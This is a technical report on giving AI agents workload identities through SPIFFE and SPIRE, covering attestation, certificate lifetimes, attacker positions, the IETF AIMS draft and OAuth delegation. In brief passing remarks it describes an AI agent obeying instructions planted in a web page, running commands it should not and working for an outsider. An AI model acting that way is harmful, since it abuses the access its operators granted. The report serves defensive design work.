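# Workload identity for AI agents: SPIFFE, software-only attestation and hardware roots of trust

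## Background: how programs prove who they are, and who controls a machine

Workload identity lets a running program prove to other programs which program it is. The older method uses a password or API key that someone created in advance and stored where the program could find it. With workload identity, the infrastructure issues the program a short-lived cryptographic credential, which the program presents when it calls other software, such as a database or payment service. The main open standard is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), and SPIRE is its reference implementation.

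A workload is any running software that needs an identity. Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig (2026) give containers, virtual machines and serverless functions as examples in *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture*, a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. AI agents, programs that repeatedly call a language model and act through tools, also fit the definition. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, treat the AI agent as a workload and propose giving it the same kind of credential as any other service. An AI agent that reads a company's mail, queries its database and pays its invoices has to prove to each of those systems that it is the program the company deployed.

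The credential is only as reliable as the check made before it is issued. In a software-only arrangement, a program on the same machine checks the caller by querying the operating system, so anyone who controls the operating system controls the result.

### Stored secrets and the first secret

An API key is a long random string. The service that issues it keeps a copy or a fingerprint of it, and the client stores it in a file or a setting and sends it with every request. *Solving the Bottom Turtle* (Feldman, Fox and colleagues, 2020), a book by engineers who build and use SPIFFE, lists the usual failures: keys turn up in public code repositories, and after a leak, all the programs that use the key have to switch at the same time, when missing one of them can cause an outage. *Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD* (Avirneni, 2025) adds that keys used in automated build systems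 linger in logs and shell histories and often grant far more access than the job needs.

A common remedy is a vault, a server that stores secrets and releases them to authorised callers. But a program that fetches its database password from the vault needs another credential to access the vault. Encrypting that credential doesn't solve the problem, because the decryption key then needs protection. Engineers call this the first-secret problem, or "secret zero". The title of the book by Feldman and colleagues alludes to it through the old joke about a world that rests on turtles all the way down. Vaults that generate a new password for each request have the same problem because, as Avirneni points out, nothing in that arrangement examines the job making the request.

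People can place the first secret by hand, but this becomes unworkable once machines are created and removed automatically. Developers can build it into the source code or the machine image, but then it leaks along with the code or image. In 2016, Joe Beda, a founding engineer of Kubernetes, proposed the alternative that became SPIFFE. The operating system already has information about every program it runs, which a local service can use to identify the caller without requiring a secret from it. This ends the regress, but it shifts trust from a stored password to the operating system, which causes most of the difficulties with workload identity on a compromised machine.

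### Keys, certificates and mutual TLS

The credentials depend on public-key cryptography. A program generates a key pair. It keeps the private key and can give the public key to anyone. The program uses the private key to compute a digital signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, and it is infeasible to produce a matching signature without the private key.

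A public key by itself doesn't show who owns it. A certificate is a document that links the key to a name, signed by a certificate authority, which is an organisation or server that others have decided to trust. Feldman and colleagues explain the procedure with two people, Bob and Alice. Bob's computer generates a key pair and sends the authority a signing request with his name and public key. The authority checks that the request came from Bob, then signs the certificate and returns it. When Bob's computer later contacts Alice's, it presents the certificate and proves that it has the private key without revealing it. Alice's computer checks the authority's signature. The authority's check on Bob is the only step that isn't mathematical. It can be anything from a person reading paperwork to an automatic test, and no later signature can correct a mistake made there.

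A root authority can delegate by signing the certificates of intermediate authorities, which then sign certificates for programs. Alice's computer has to store only the root's certificate. In the ordinary form of the scheme, any authority in the tree can sign a certificate for any name, so one dishonest or compromised intermediate can let an impostor pose as Bob.

Certificates also expire. An authority can cancel one early by publishing a revocation list, but Feldman and colleagues observe that most software keeps trusting certificates when it cannot reach the list. Short lifetimes are the practical substitute. *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* (Vega, 2020) gives SPIRE's default lifetime as one hour, so a thief who copies a key but doesn't keep access to the machine can use it for at most an hour.

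Programs use certificates mainly in Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts web traffic. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) is the current specification. On the web, normally only the server presents a certificate, and the visitor types a password. In mutual TLS, both ends present certificates, so two programs can verify each other without trusting the network between them. Each program signs a record of the opening messages with its private key. The other checks that signature against the public key in the certificate, and checks the certificate against an authority it trusts. The opening messages contain fresh random values, so an eavesdropper who records the exchange cannot replay the signature in a later connection.

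### Bearer tokens and credentials that need a key

A bearer token works like a cinema ticket. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines it as a token that anyone who has it can use in the same way, without proving that they hold a cryptographic key. API keys are bearer credentials. Many signed tokens are too, which often causes confusion. A JSON Web Token (JWT), a short text of named fields with a signature attached, lets the recipient verify who issued it and that nobody has altered it since, but the signature doesn't show who is presenting it.

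Bearer tokens travel with the request and can leak like any other text. Salowey and colleagues mention applications that log the headers of incoming requests, including tokens, and the logs then pass to systems with weaker access controls. An expiry time and a field naming the one service that should accept the token both limit the damage. Static API keys usually have neither, and Kasselman and colleagues call them an "antipattern" for AI agents.

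The alternative to a bearer token is a credential that is useless without a private key, such as a certificate in mutual TLS. *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell, Salowey and colleagues, 2026) defines another in the form of a token, which contains the workload's name, an expiry time and the workload's public key. Whoever presents the token must also prove possession of the matching private key, for instance by signing part of the request, so a copy found in a log is unusable on its own. The draft forbids using it as a bearer token. Bearer tokens remain in use partly because proxies and load balancers often end one TLS connection and open another, so the caller's certificate does not authenticate it directly to the service behind the proxy. Vega recommends certificates wherever the network layout permits them.

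Proof of possession shows that someone at the other end can use the private key. It does not show that the program there is unmodified, or that the program should get what it requests, which is a separate decision called authorisation. The private key is generally held in the program's memory, so an attacker who can read that memory can steal the key as easily as they could steal a token.

### Processes, containers and virtual machines

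A process is a running program together with its memory. The kernel is the core of the operating system. It runs with the processor's full privileges, allots memory to processes, and controls which files, network connections and other processes each of them can reach. One process normally cannot read another's memory, but only because the kernel prevents it.

Each process runs under a user number. Number zero belongs to root, the administrator, whom the kernel exempts from most of its permission checks. On an ordinary Linux machine root can attach a debugger to any process and read or rewrite its memory, replace program files on disk, and load new code into the kernel. Some kernel settings limit these powers, but root can usually change the settings and reboot, unless something outside the operating system checks how the machine started.

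A container is a group of ordinary processes to which the kernel shows a restricted view, so from the inside it looks like a separate computer with its own files, network address and list of processes. Unlike virtual machines, containers share a kernel with the host, as *The Ideal Versus the Real* (2019), a history of both technologies, explains. Kubernetes, the most widely used system for running containers across many machines, starts them in pods. A pod is a group of one or more containers that run together on one machine, which Kubernetes calls a node. If an AI agent and a payments service run in separate pods on the same node, they share a kernel even if they have different names, credentials and owners. Root on the node can list the processes of both pods and copy the private keys out of their memory. Root inside a container is normally much weaker because the kernel confines it too,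 but a kernel flaw or a careless configuration can remove that confinement.

Each virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on a hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer among several virtual ones. Root in one virtual machine has no power over the others unless the hypervisor has a flaw. But the hypervisor allocates every virtual machine's memory and can normally read it, so the cloud provider's administrators, who control the hypervisor, have power over a rented node even when the customer has root on it. Confidential virtual machines are designed to prevent this by having the processor encrypt their memory.

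### Attestation and its roles

Attestation means producing and checking evidence about a machine or program before trusting it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the common terms for the parties involved. An attester produces evidence, a set of claims about its own state. A verifier compares the evidence with a policy and issues a result. A relying party, the service with something to protect, uses the result to decide whether to deal with the attester.

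The result can reach the relying party in two ways. In what RFC 9334 calls the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to the verifier. In the passport model, the attester goes to the verifier first, collects a result, and shows it to any number of relying parties. Workload identity mostly follows the passport model, with the short-lived credential as the passport. The relying party sees the credential but never the evidence, so it cannot tell whether the check behind the credential was rigorous or weak unless the issuer records this in the credential or discloses it some other way.

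RFC 9334 also divides the attester into a target environment, which is being examined, and an attesting environment, which collects claims about it. The claims are useful only if the target cannot falsify what the attesting environment collects. When the target is a process and the collector is another program on the same kernel, the process cannot falsify the claims, but root can, because root can alter both programs. RFC 9334 allows a verifier to appraise software on the assumption that the layers below it report truthfully, but adds that assurance is stronger when hardware or read-only code vouches for the information. Attestation is software-only when an administrator of the machine can alter the evidence and no separate hardware signs it. In hardware-backed attestation, the evidence is signed with a key that the operating system cannot read. Such keys are most commonly held in a trusted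 platform module (TPM), which is a chip or firmware component.

SPIRE's documentation calls the collector on each node the SPIRE Agent, a usage that predates the current AI products. The architecture draft by Salowey and colleagues uses "agent" for a program that hands credentials to workloads and, some pages later, for AI agents that are themselves the workloads. This report uses "node agent" for the program that checks local processes and hands them credentials, and "AI agent" for the program that calls a language model. An AI agent gets its credentials from the node agent, which does not itself involve a language model.

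### Five attackers

Any claim that an identity system is secure is a claim about particular attackers. Five positions cover the cases that matter for workload identity.

| Attacker | What the attacker controls | What that allows |
|---|---|---|
| Network attacker | The connections between machines | Reading, altering, blocking and replaying traffic |
| Unprivileged process on the node | A program under an ordinary user number or in a container | Calling local services and reading whatever the kernel permits |
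| Privileged local attacker | Root or the kernel on the node | Reading and altering every process on the node, including the node agent |
| Host operator | The hypervisor beneath a virtual machine | Reading and altering an ordinary virtual machine's memory, pausing it, copying its disk |
| Physical attacker | The hardware itself | Probing the wiring, swapping components, starting the machine from other software |

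An attacker can move between these positions. A malicious software package usually starts as an unprivileged process. So does an AI agent that follows instructions planted in a web page and runs a command it should not. If that command exploits a kernel flaw, the attacker becomes root. A Kubernetes administrator who may start privileged containers can become root without an exploit. The host operator of an ordinary virtual machine can do anything to the guest's programs that the guest's own root can do. A physical server that its owner runs directly has no separate host operator. Physical access depends heavily on where the machine is, and Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier may reasonably trust a device on its owner's premises but reject the same model in someone else's hands.

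## SPIFFE identifiers and how SPIRE issues credentials

SPIFFE is a set of specifications that define how to write a workload's name, what a credential carrying that name must contain, and how a program on a machine obtains one. SPIRE and other software follow these specifications. Several large companies had already built similar private systems. Google's gave each program an identity from its runtime environment and applied it to all the program's network traffic. Netflix's checked which machine image a cloud instance was running, then issued the instance a certificate. In 2016, Joe Beda proposed using X.509, the certificate format of the web, because most software could already read it, and giving programs names that did not depend on network addresses. The standard includes both ideas. After his proposal, engineers who had worked on private systems like these met at Netflix and, according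 to Feldman and colleagues, realised that they had all built much the same thing.

The project belongs to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which also hosts Kubernetes. Segat (2026), in *Federating Trust Perimeters*, describes it as a community-driven open-source project whose specification and reference implementation evolved together without a standards body. The agenda of SPIFFE's *Community Day 2026*, a tenth-anniversary meeting in London, lists maintainers from Bloomberg, Teleport and Defakto as the speakers for the project updates.

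Suppose a company runs two AI agents in separate pods on one Kubernetes node, a virtual machine rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). The research agent looks into suppliers and reads the open web. The payments agent pays invoices through an internal ledger service, which should accept payments only from that agent.

### Names, trust domains and bundles

A workload's name is a SPIFFE ID, written like a web address. The company might choose these two:

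```
spiffe://example.org/ai/research
spiffe://example.org/ai/payments
```

Here `example.org` is the trust domain and the rest is the path. SPIFFE's core specification limits both parts to letters, digits, dots, dashes and underscores, and recommends at most 2,048 bytes for the whole name. It gives the path no fixed meaning, so an administrator can use it for a service name, copy the labels Kubernetes already uses, or fill it with a random string and keep the details in a separate database. The "ai" in the company's names is only a local convention, so software elsewhere cannot infer from it that the program calls a language model.

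A trust domain is a set of names together with the authority whose keys sign credentials for them. A company can run several, for instance one for testing and one for production, so that nobody can use the test system's keys to create a production identity. No central body registers trust domain names, so two organisations can both choose `example.org`. Neither could then impersonate the other, because they sign with different keys and each one's credentials would fail verification in the other's systems. But they couldn't arrange to accept each other's credentials, which is called federation. The specification advises operators to build the name from an internet domain they own.

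To check a credential, a program needs the authority's public keys. A trust bundle is the collection of these keys for one trust domain, and its contents change as the authority replaces them. SPIFFE's specification of trust domains and bundles gives an example in which a root certificate is valid from 1 January to 1 April. On 15 February the authority adds a second root to the bundle, and programs with the new bundle accept credentials signed under either root. The bundle includes an instruction to check for updates every 28 days, so all programs should have the second root by mid-March, two weeks before the first expires. When the authority removes a key, programs that fetch the new bundle reject everything that key signed.

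A program that deals with several trust domains has a bundle for each, and must check a credential only against the bundle for the trust domain in the credential's name. Otherwise, as in an ordinary certificate hierarchy, a supplier's authority could sign a certificate for `spiffe://example.org/ai/payments` and the company's ledger would accept it. X.509 can restrict an authority to certain names, but too few software libraries support this for names of this type. SPIFFE's specification of the Workload API, the interface through which programs fetch credentials, therefore relies on choosing the right bundle instead.

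### The three credential formats

A SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document (SVID) contains a SPIFFE ID and the authority's signature. Two of the three formats also contain a public key, and the third is a bearer token.

An X.509-SVID is a certificate with the SPIFFE ID in the field where a website's certificate has its domain name. The SPIFFE specification *X509-SVID* permits exactly one SPIFFE ID per certificate and requires recipients to reject any certificate with more, since two names would complicate access rules and audit logs. Workloads present the certificate in mutual TLS, where they must prove they hold its private key, so a copy is useless without that key.

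The JWT-SVID is a signed token with no workload key in it. It must name its subject, expiry time and audience, meaning the service or services that should accept it. If the payments AI agent obtains one token for both the ledger and a reporting service, the reporting service can forward it to the ledger and pose as the agent. SPIFFE's *JWT-SVID* strongly recommends a single audience for this reason. Even with a single audience, an eavesdropper who captures the token can replay it to that service until it expires. Operators who don't need this format can switch it off.

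The WIT-SVID is the newest SVID format. It adapts the key-bound token that Campbell and colleagues define, so it is also not a bearer token. SPIFFE's *WIT-SVID* forbids sending it in the HTTP header normally used for bearer tokens, because a server that expects an ordinary JWT might accept it without requiring proof of possession. An X.509-SVID authenticates a connection, whereas a WIT-SVID typically authenticates a single request, so it still works behind a proxy. The specification is still "incubating", implementations may omit the format, and SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* lists it as an experimental option that is off by default.

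### How a node joins

SPIRE consists of a server, plus a node agent on every machine that runs identified workloads. The server has the signing keys and a database of rules. When it first starts, it creates its own root certificate, unless the operator has connected it to an existing certificate authority.

Before a node agent can obtain anything for the programs on its machine, it has to prove to the server which machine that is. SPIRE calls this node attestation, and SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* follows it through on AWS:

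1. The node agent starts with a copy of the trust bundle that the operator supplied, which lets it recognise the genuine server.
2. It obtains an instance identity document from AWS, a statement of which virtual machine this is, and sends it to the server over TLS.
3. The server checks the document with AWS. It also looks up further facts about the machine, such as the tags that the company has attached to it, and records them as node selectors.
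4. The server issues the node agent an SVID of its own, under a name built from the AWS account, region and instance number. The two then communicate over mutual TLS.

SPIRE has a setting for test systems that skips step 1. When it is on, an attacker who controls the network can pose as the server and issue identities.

The server relies on AWS to verify the machine's identity. Microsoft's and Google's clouds offer similar proofs, and a Kubernetes cluster can verify the identity of its own nodes. A company with its own hardware can use a certificate already installed on the machine, or the machine's TPM. If none of these is available, the server can generate a join token, a string that the operator gives to the node agent. The token is again a stored first secret, but it is much less dangerous than an API key because it works only once and, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration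 Reference*, expires after ten minutes by default.

### Registration entries

The server's rules are called registration entries. Each consists of a SPIFFE ID, one or more selectors, and a parent ID that determines on which nodes the rule applies. The parent can be one particular node agent or an alias for a group of nodes. SPIFFE's *Registering workloads* gives the command syntax, with which the company's administrator could write three entries:

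```
spire-server entry create -node \
    -spiffeID spiffe://example.org/ai-nodes \
    -selector aws_iid:tag:pool:ai

spire-server entry create \
    -parentID spiffe://example.org/ai-nodes \
    -spiffeID spiffe://example.org/ai/research \
    -selector k8s:ns:research \
    -selector k8s:sa:web-reader

spire-server entry create \
    -parentID spiffe://example.org/ai-nodes \
    -spiffeID spiffe://example.org/ai/payments \
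    -selector k8s:ns:payments \
    -selector k8s:sa:invoice-payer
```

The first entry creates the alias `ai-nodes` for any machine whose `pool` tag in AWS is `ai`. The other two entries cover the AI agents. In their selectors, `ns` stands for namespace, a partition of a Kubernetes cluster, and `sa` stands for service account, the name under which a pod runs. The payments entry lets a process have the name `spiffe://example.org/ai/payments` if it runs in the `payments` namespace, in a pod that runs as `invoice-payer`, on a machine in `ai-nodes`.

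The server sends each node agent only the entries whose parent is that node agent's ID, the entries that belong to any alias the machine qualifies for, and any entries beneath these. A machine that hosts only the company's public website therefore never receives the entry for the payments AI agent. By default, the server refreshes its list of entries every five seconds and node agents check for changes at the same interval, so a new entry normally takes effect within about ten seconds.

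On receiving the entries, the node agent generates a key pair for each one, sends the server a signing request and stores the certificate that comes back. By default it does this before any workload asks, so it can hold the private key for `/ai/payments` before the payments AI agent has started. This also means the server signs the certificate without any evidence about the program that will use it. The server has established only which machine sent the request and that the machine is entitled to the entry. The node agent alone decides which process gets the key.

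### From local socket to credential

When the payments AI agent starts, it has no password or key. It gets its identity in a procedure called workload attestation:

1. The payments AI agent connects to the node agent through a Unix domain socket, a file that programs on the same machine use to exchange data, and asks for an SVID.
2. The node agent asks the kernel which process is at the other end of the socket. The kernel returns a process number, say 4120.
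3. The node agent passes that number to its plugins, which gather facts about the process from the kernel and from other software on the node.
4. The plugins return the facts as selectors.
5. The node agent compares these selectors with the registration entries it has stored. If one matches, it returns the SVID, the private key and the trust bundle. If none does, it refuses with a "PermissionDenied" error.

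Step 3 depends on the plugin. The Unix plugin reads the process's user and group numbers. The Kubernetes plugin needs more steps because the kernel has no record of Kubernetes namespaces or service accounts. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced these steps. The plugin reads the process's control group, a kernel record that shows which container the process belongs to, and extracts the container and pod identifiers. It then requests a list of the node's pods from the kubelet, the program that runs containers on each Kubernetes node, finds the pod with the matching identifiers, and turns its details into selectors. Similar plugins exist for Docker containers, Linux system services and jobs on scientific computing clusters.

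The workload takes no active part in this process. SPIFFE's specification of the local endpoint forbids the node agent from requiring a password or key, because a program that has just started has none. The request must contain one fixed, public header, which protects programs that fetch addresses supplied by strangers, as the research AI agent does constantly. An attacker can trick such a program into sending a request to a service on its own machine, but an attacker who controls only the address cannot add the header, so the node agent rejects the request.

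The payments AI agent cannot authenticate the node agent cryptographically either, because the trust bundle it would need arrives in the node agent's reply. It has to assume that the program listening on the socket is the real node agent.

The node agent cannot prepare a JWT-SVID in advance, because the workload has to name an audience when it requests one. SPIFFE's newer Broker API also lets a program called a broker collect SVIDs for workloads that it represents.

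### The matching rule

An entry matches when the node agent has collected every selector in it for the workload (*E* ⊆ *W*, where *E* is the set of selectors in the entry and *W* is the set collected). The agent then returns the SVID. Extra selectors in *W* make no difference. Under the company's two workload entries, three callers on the node would get the following results.

| Caller | Some of the selectors collected | Result |
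|---|---|---|
| Payments AI agent | `k8s:ns:payments`, `k8s:sa:invoice-payer`, `unix:uid:1000` | SVID for `/ai/payments` |
| Research AI agent | `k8s:ns:research`, `k8s:sa:web-reader`, `unix:uid:1000` | SVID for `/ai/research` |
| Debugging pod in the payments namespace | `k8s:ns:payments`, `k8s:sa:default`, `unix:uid:0` | Refused |

The node agent refuses the debugging pod because the pod has only one of the two selectors that the payments entry requires. If the administrator had left the service account out of the entry, the pod would have received the payments identity. An entry with only the selector `unix:uid:1000` would be worse, because both AI agents run under that user ID inside their containers. Both would match, and the research AI agent could obtain the payments identity. When several entries match one process, the node agent returns an SVID for each.

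An administrator can also make an entry stricter by requiring a particular cryptographic hash of the container image. The selectors that Unit 42 collected from a test pod include both the image and its hash. An entry that requires a hash excludes a pod running any other image, even under the right service account, but each new release of the software then needs a new or updated entry.

Kubernetes selectors cannot distinguish between programs inside the same container. If the research AI agent runs a shell command there, the command has a different process ID but the same namespace, service account and image, so it can call the socket itself and will receive the same SVID. Selectors such as the user ID help only if the command runs as a different user.

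All of this depends on accurate information from the kernel and the kubelet, which someone with root on the node can falsify.

### How long credentials last

According to SPIFFE's server reference, an X.509-SVID lasts one hour by default and a JWT-SVID lasts five minutes. The node agent's SVID also lasts one hour, and the server's signing key lasts 24 hours. Administrators can set different lifetimes for individual entries. The reference's sample configuration file sets six hours for X.509-SVIDs and 72 hours for the signing key, so operators who start from it get longer lifetimes than the defaults.

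The node agent replaces an X.509-SVID when half its lifetime has passed. With the default settings, the copy it holds normally has between 30 and 60 minutes left, so a stolen key works for that long. If the server goes down, the first workloads can run out of valid certificates after about half an hour.

Operators who need to survive longer outages can set an availability target, which makes the node agent renew earlier. The target must be at least 24 hours, and SPIFFE's node agent reference requires the SVID's lifetime to exceed it by at least 12 hours, so the certificate must last at least 36 hours. With that setting, a key stolen from the node stays useful for at least a day.

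Deleting a registration entry does not shorten the life of certificates already issued under it. The node agent stops supplying the SVID, and a well-behaved workload will stop using its copy, but anyone else with the private key can keep using the certificate until it expires. The operator can prevent this only by removing the authority's signing key from the trust bundle, which is a much more drastic step.

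### One mutual TLS connection

Suppose the payments AI agent now needs to pay an invoice. The ledger runs on another node, where it got an SVID for `spiffe://example.org/ledger` in the same way.

The payments AI agent connects to the ledger's network address, and the ledger sends its certificate. The agent, or more likely a library inside it, reads the SPIFFE ID in the certificate, finds the trust domain `example.org` and selects the bundle for that domain. It then makes the usual mutual TLS checks using the roots in that bundle.

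SPIFFE adds checks that ordinary TLS software does not make. The certificate must contain exactly one SPIFFE ID, with a path after the trust domain. It must also belong to a workload, not a signing authority. An authority's certificate carries the trust domain's name without a path, and SPIFFE's certificate specification forbids using it to authenticate a connection.

Finally, the payments AI agent checks that the name in the certificate is `spiffe://example.org/ledger`, the one in its configuration. A web browser would instead check that the certificate matches the address in the address bar. If the payments AI agent accepted any valid certificate from `example.org`, the research AI agent could pose as the ledger.

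The payments AI agent then sends its own certificate and signature, and the ledger makes the same checks on them. These checks establish that the caller can use the private key for `spiffe://example.org/ai/payments`. The ledger must use its own access rules or a separate policy engine to decide whether that name may transfer money, because SPIFFE "strictly solves authentication", as Segat puts it. If the research AI agent connects, the handshake also succeeds, but the ledger reads `/ai/research` in the agent's certificate and rejects the payment.

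TLS normally checks certificates only when a connection opens, so a connection can stay open after its certificates expire. A service that relies on short certificate lifetimes therefore has to close long-running connections periodically.

### What a valid SVID asserts

When the ledger accepts the certificate, it relies on three claims. First, the authority for `example.org` signed the name `/ai/payments` together with this public key. Second, the authority signed them because an attested node agent, on a machine entitled to that entry, requested the certificate. Third, that node agent releases the private key only to a process whose selectors match the entry. The ledger can verify the signature itself. For the other two claims, it depends on the SPIRE server and the node agent, which relies on information from the kernel and the kubelet.

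Much that a relying party might want to know is outside this chain:

- Which code is running. The namespace and service account show where Kubernetes placed the pod. A selector for the image hash narrows this down to the image from which the container started, but the process may have loaded or downloaded other code since.
- Which process is calling. Several copies of a workload on one node can share a key, and SPIFFE's specification for WIT-SVIDs explicitly allows this.
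- The condition of the machine. The document from AWS identifies the virtual machine. It is not evidence that the kernel is unmodified, for which the server would need measurements from something like a TPM.
- How strict the check was. A certificate issued under a careless entry with one selector can look exactly like one issued under a careful entry with five.
- Whether extra information in the credential is still true, or means the same thing elsewhere. Operators can add details such as a role or an owner. SPIFFE's core specification warns that these can change before the SVID expires, and that an "admin" in one trust domain is not an "admin" in another.
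- What the workload is about to do, and for whom. If a hostile web page persuades the research AI agent to work for someone else, its namespace and service account stay the same, and the node agent goes on renewing its SVID every half hour.

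## What the identifier names when the workload is an AI agent

The identifier `spiffe://example.org/ai/payments` in a certificate shows the ledger which of the company's programs is calling. For an ordinary service that is usually enough, because the program's code determines what it does. An AI agent's behaviour also depends on the model it calls, its standing instructions and everything it has read since it started. Lombardo, in *Assembly Required* (July 2026), points out that an agent chooses its tools and the order it uses them in by reasoning that did not exist when its owner deployed it. An agent can therefore behave very differently from one hour to the next under the same identifier.

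### Five things a name could refer to

Suppose the company runs three copies of the payments AI agent, and Dana, an accounts clerk, asks one of them to pay the week's invoices. The name in the credential could refer to any of these:

- The deployed program. The company's registration entry works this way. All three copies have the same name, and it survives restarts and new releases.
- One running copy. If each copy had its own name, the ledger could block one that misbehaved and keep serving the other two.
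- One session, meaning a single task or conversation. A copy may work for Dana in the morning and for a colleague in the afternoon, with a separate history for each. A malicious invoice that it reads for Dana affects only her session, unless the program carries memory over.
- The combination of model, prompt and tools. If a developer deletes the instruction that forbids payments above £10,000, the AI agent may behave quite differently under an unchanged SPIFFE ID. The model often runs on another company's servers, where an update changes nothing on the node.
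- The user. Dana has her own permission to pay invoices, which is separate from anything the company allows the program to do.

An administrator could try to put any of these into the path of a SPIFFE ID, but the node agent can give callers different names only if their selectors differ. Two sessions inside one process have identical selectors, so no registration entry can separate them. Similarly, a selector for the image hash covers the prompt only if the developer built the prompt into the container image.

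### The IETF's model

The most developed proposal is the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), a conceptual model by Kasselman and five others, who work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. It defines no new protocol. Lombardo, a co-author, says the field had "an assembly gap", whereas others saw a shortage of standards. The group published its latest text on 6 July 2026. The IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE, has since adopted the work and continues it as draft-ietf-wimse-aims. It is still a draft, and API Evangelist, a site about programming interfaces, noted in August 2026 that none of the WIMSE documents had yet become a finished standard.

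The model is based on the claim that "agents are workloads". In it, an AI agent is a program that repeatedly sends the available context to a language model, uses the output to help select a tool, calls the tool, and adds the result to the context for the next round. The language model is a separate component that the program calls over a connection, much as it calls the ledger, so the identifier names the program rather than the language model. The July text also forbids giving the language model access to any credentials, so that nobody can trick it into disclosing them.

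Every AI agent must have exactly one identifier, which may be a SPIFFE ID. It must stay the same for the lifetime of the workload identity, because access rules, delegation and audit records all refer to it. Of the five candidates, the deployed program best fits these requirements. The difference between a program and its running copies is still under discussion. According to IETF notes from the July WIMSE meeting in Vienna, Joseph Salowey listed "workload vs workload instance" among the recent changes to the group's architecture draft. AIMS has no identifier for a session or for a combination of model and prompt, although a credential may carry further attributes. The user appears in a separate token.

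AIMS arranges the work in layers, each of which depends on those beneath it. For the payments AI agent they would be, from the bottom:

1. Identifier: the name `spiffe://example.org/ai/payments`.
2. Credentials: a short-lived SVID that ties the name to a key.
3. Provisioning: SPIRE checks the program, issues the SVID and renews it.
4. Authentication: the program proves possession of its key to the ledger, through mutual TLS or by signing each request.
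5. Authorisation: the ledger decides whether this caller may make this payment.
6. Monitoring and remediation: the company logs each decision, and if something looks wrong, the services involved notify each other and cut access.

Policy and compliance run alongside all six layers. An error low in the stack affects the layers above it, so a careful rule at the ledger gives little protection if SPIRE issued the payments identifier to the wrong process.

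The stack has no step for retiring an AI agent. Yaron Sheffer asked for one in June, in a review of an earlier text. Bu (2026) quotes the review in full in a reply on the group's mailing list. Sheffer also wanted guidance on how long to keep an old identifier and in which registry, because investigators may need to look it up long after the agent has gone. The July text still lists only first issue and renewal.

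### Attestation and hardware keys in AIMS

In March, Kasselman and colleagues presented attestation as a separate item, between credentials and provisioning. A later revision merged it into provisioning and renamed it "posture assessment", which means evaluating signals about the AI agent, its software and its environment. These signals may include evidence signed by hardware, measurements of software, records of where the code came from, information from Kubernetes, or the operator's own assertions. One signal may be enough where the risk is low, but riskier deployments may need several independent ones.

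The document does not require any particular mechanism, form of evidence or kind of verifier. It recommends a TPM or similar hardware where available, because this makes a private key harder to steal, but such hardware is "not required for interoperability". The obvious reason is that the document has to cover many platforms. At an online meeting in June, recorded in the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), co-author Yaroslav Rosomakho described provisioning as very dependent on the platform. A rented server, an employee's laptop and a cloud function do not offer the same signals.

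The drawback is that the label covers checks of very different strength. A company that relies on the namespace and service account reported by the node's own software follows AIMS as fully as one that verifies a TPM's signature before issuing a credential.

### NIST's position

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began its own work in February with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to software agents, mainly AI agents. SPIFFE and SPIRE are among the standards under consideration, according to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*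 (Galluzzo, 2026). In March, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) replied to a separate NIST request for information on the security of AI agents. The foundation maintains widely used login standards and had published a white paper on AI agents and identity in October 2025. The group wrote that people and AI agents expect fine-grained answers from identity systems that are still maturing.

In August, NIST's *Back to the Future*, which draws partly on comments on the concept paper, argued that AI agents should be "first-class entities with their own unique identifiers", credentials and permissions, all bound to the user or system that operates them. It mainly opposes the practice of giving an AI agent a person's password, because nobody can then tell from the records which of the two acted. The post names SPIFFE and OAuth 2.0 as suitable for companies. It is no stricter than AIMS about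 hardware. It reports a common belief that cloud deployments will be safer, partly because they can use hardware roots of trust (components that the checks on everything else depend on), but predicts that AI agents will continue to run on local machines anyway.

### Identity and delegated authority

When Dana asks for the invoices to be paid, the ledger needs to know which program is calling and on whose authority. An SVID answers only the first question. For the second, AIMS uses OAuth 2.0, a framework in which a user grants a program limited access without handing over a password. In its usual form the procedure goes as follows:

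1. The payments AI agent sends Dana's browser to the company's authorisation server, which issues access tokens.
2. Dana logs in there and approves the access that the program wants.
3. The server passes a code back to the AI agent through the browser.
4. The AI agent redeems the code, and proves its own identity to the server with its SVID.
5. The server returns an access token for the ledger.

The main fields of the token might look like this:

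```
client_id: spiffe://example.org/ai/payments
sub:       dana
aud:       ledger
scope:     invoices:pay
```

The `client_id` field names the AI agent and `sub` names the person it acts for. Kasselman and colleagues require the ledger to take both into account, so it can refuse a payment that Dana may make herself but may not delegate, or one that the agent may make for her manager but not for her. For a nightly job with no user, the agent requests a token using only its SVID.

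Delegation can continue past the ledger, for example when the ledger has to call a bank gateway to complete the payment. Forwarding the token it received would expose that token in the gateway's logs. In token exchange, the ledger instead gives the token to the authorisation server and gets back a different one, meant only for the gateway. A transaction token is narrower still, because it can contain the amount of one payment, and services inside the company will not accept it for another payment.

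Sheffer objected that the draft never explains when all this is necessary. If one program calls another in the same trust domain and no user is involved, the recipient can use the SPIFFE ID to decide whether to accept the call, without an authorisation server. He proposed making that the baseline and adding OAuth only when a call has to convey delegated authority. Pieter Kasselman agreed in June that the text could be more specific, but added that organisations often run several authorisation systems at once and need room to fit them in. The July text does not include Sheffer's two tiers.

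### Identical copies and sub-agents

The three copies of the payments AI agent present the same SPIFFE ID. If one starts making strange payments, the ledger's log shows `/ai/payments` for all three, and a rule that blocks that ID stops them all. This makes it harder to meet NIST's demand for accountability, because an investigation may need to know which copy made the payments.

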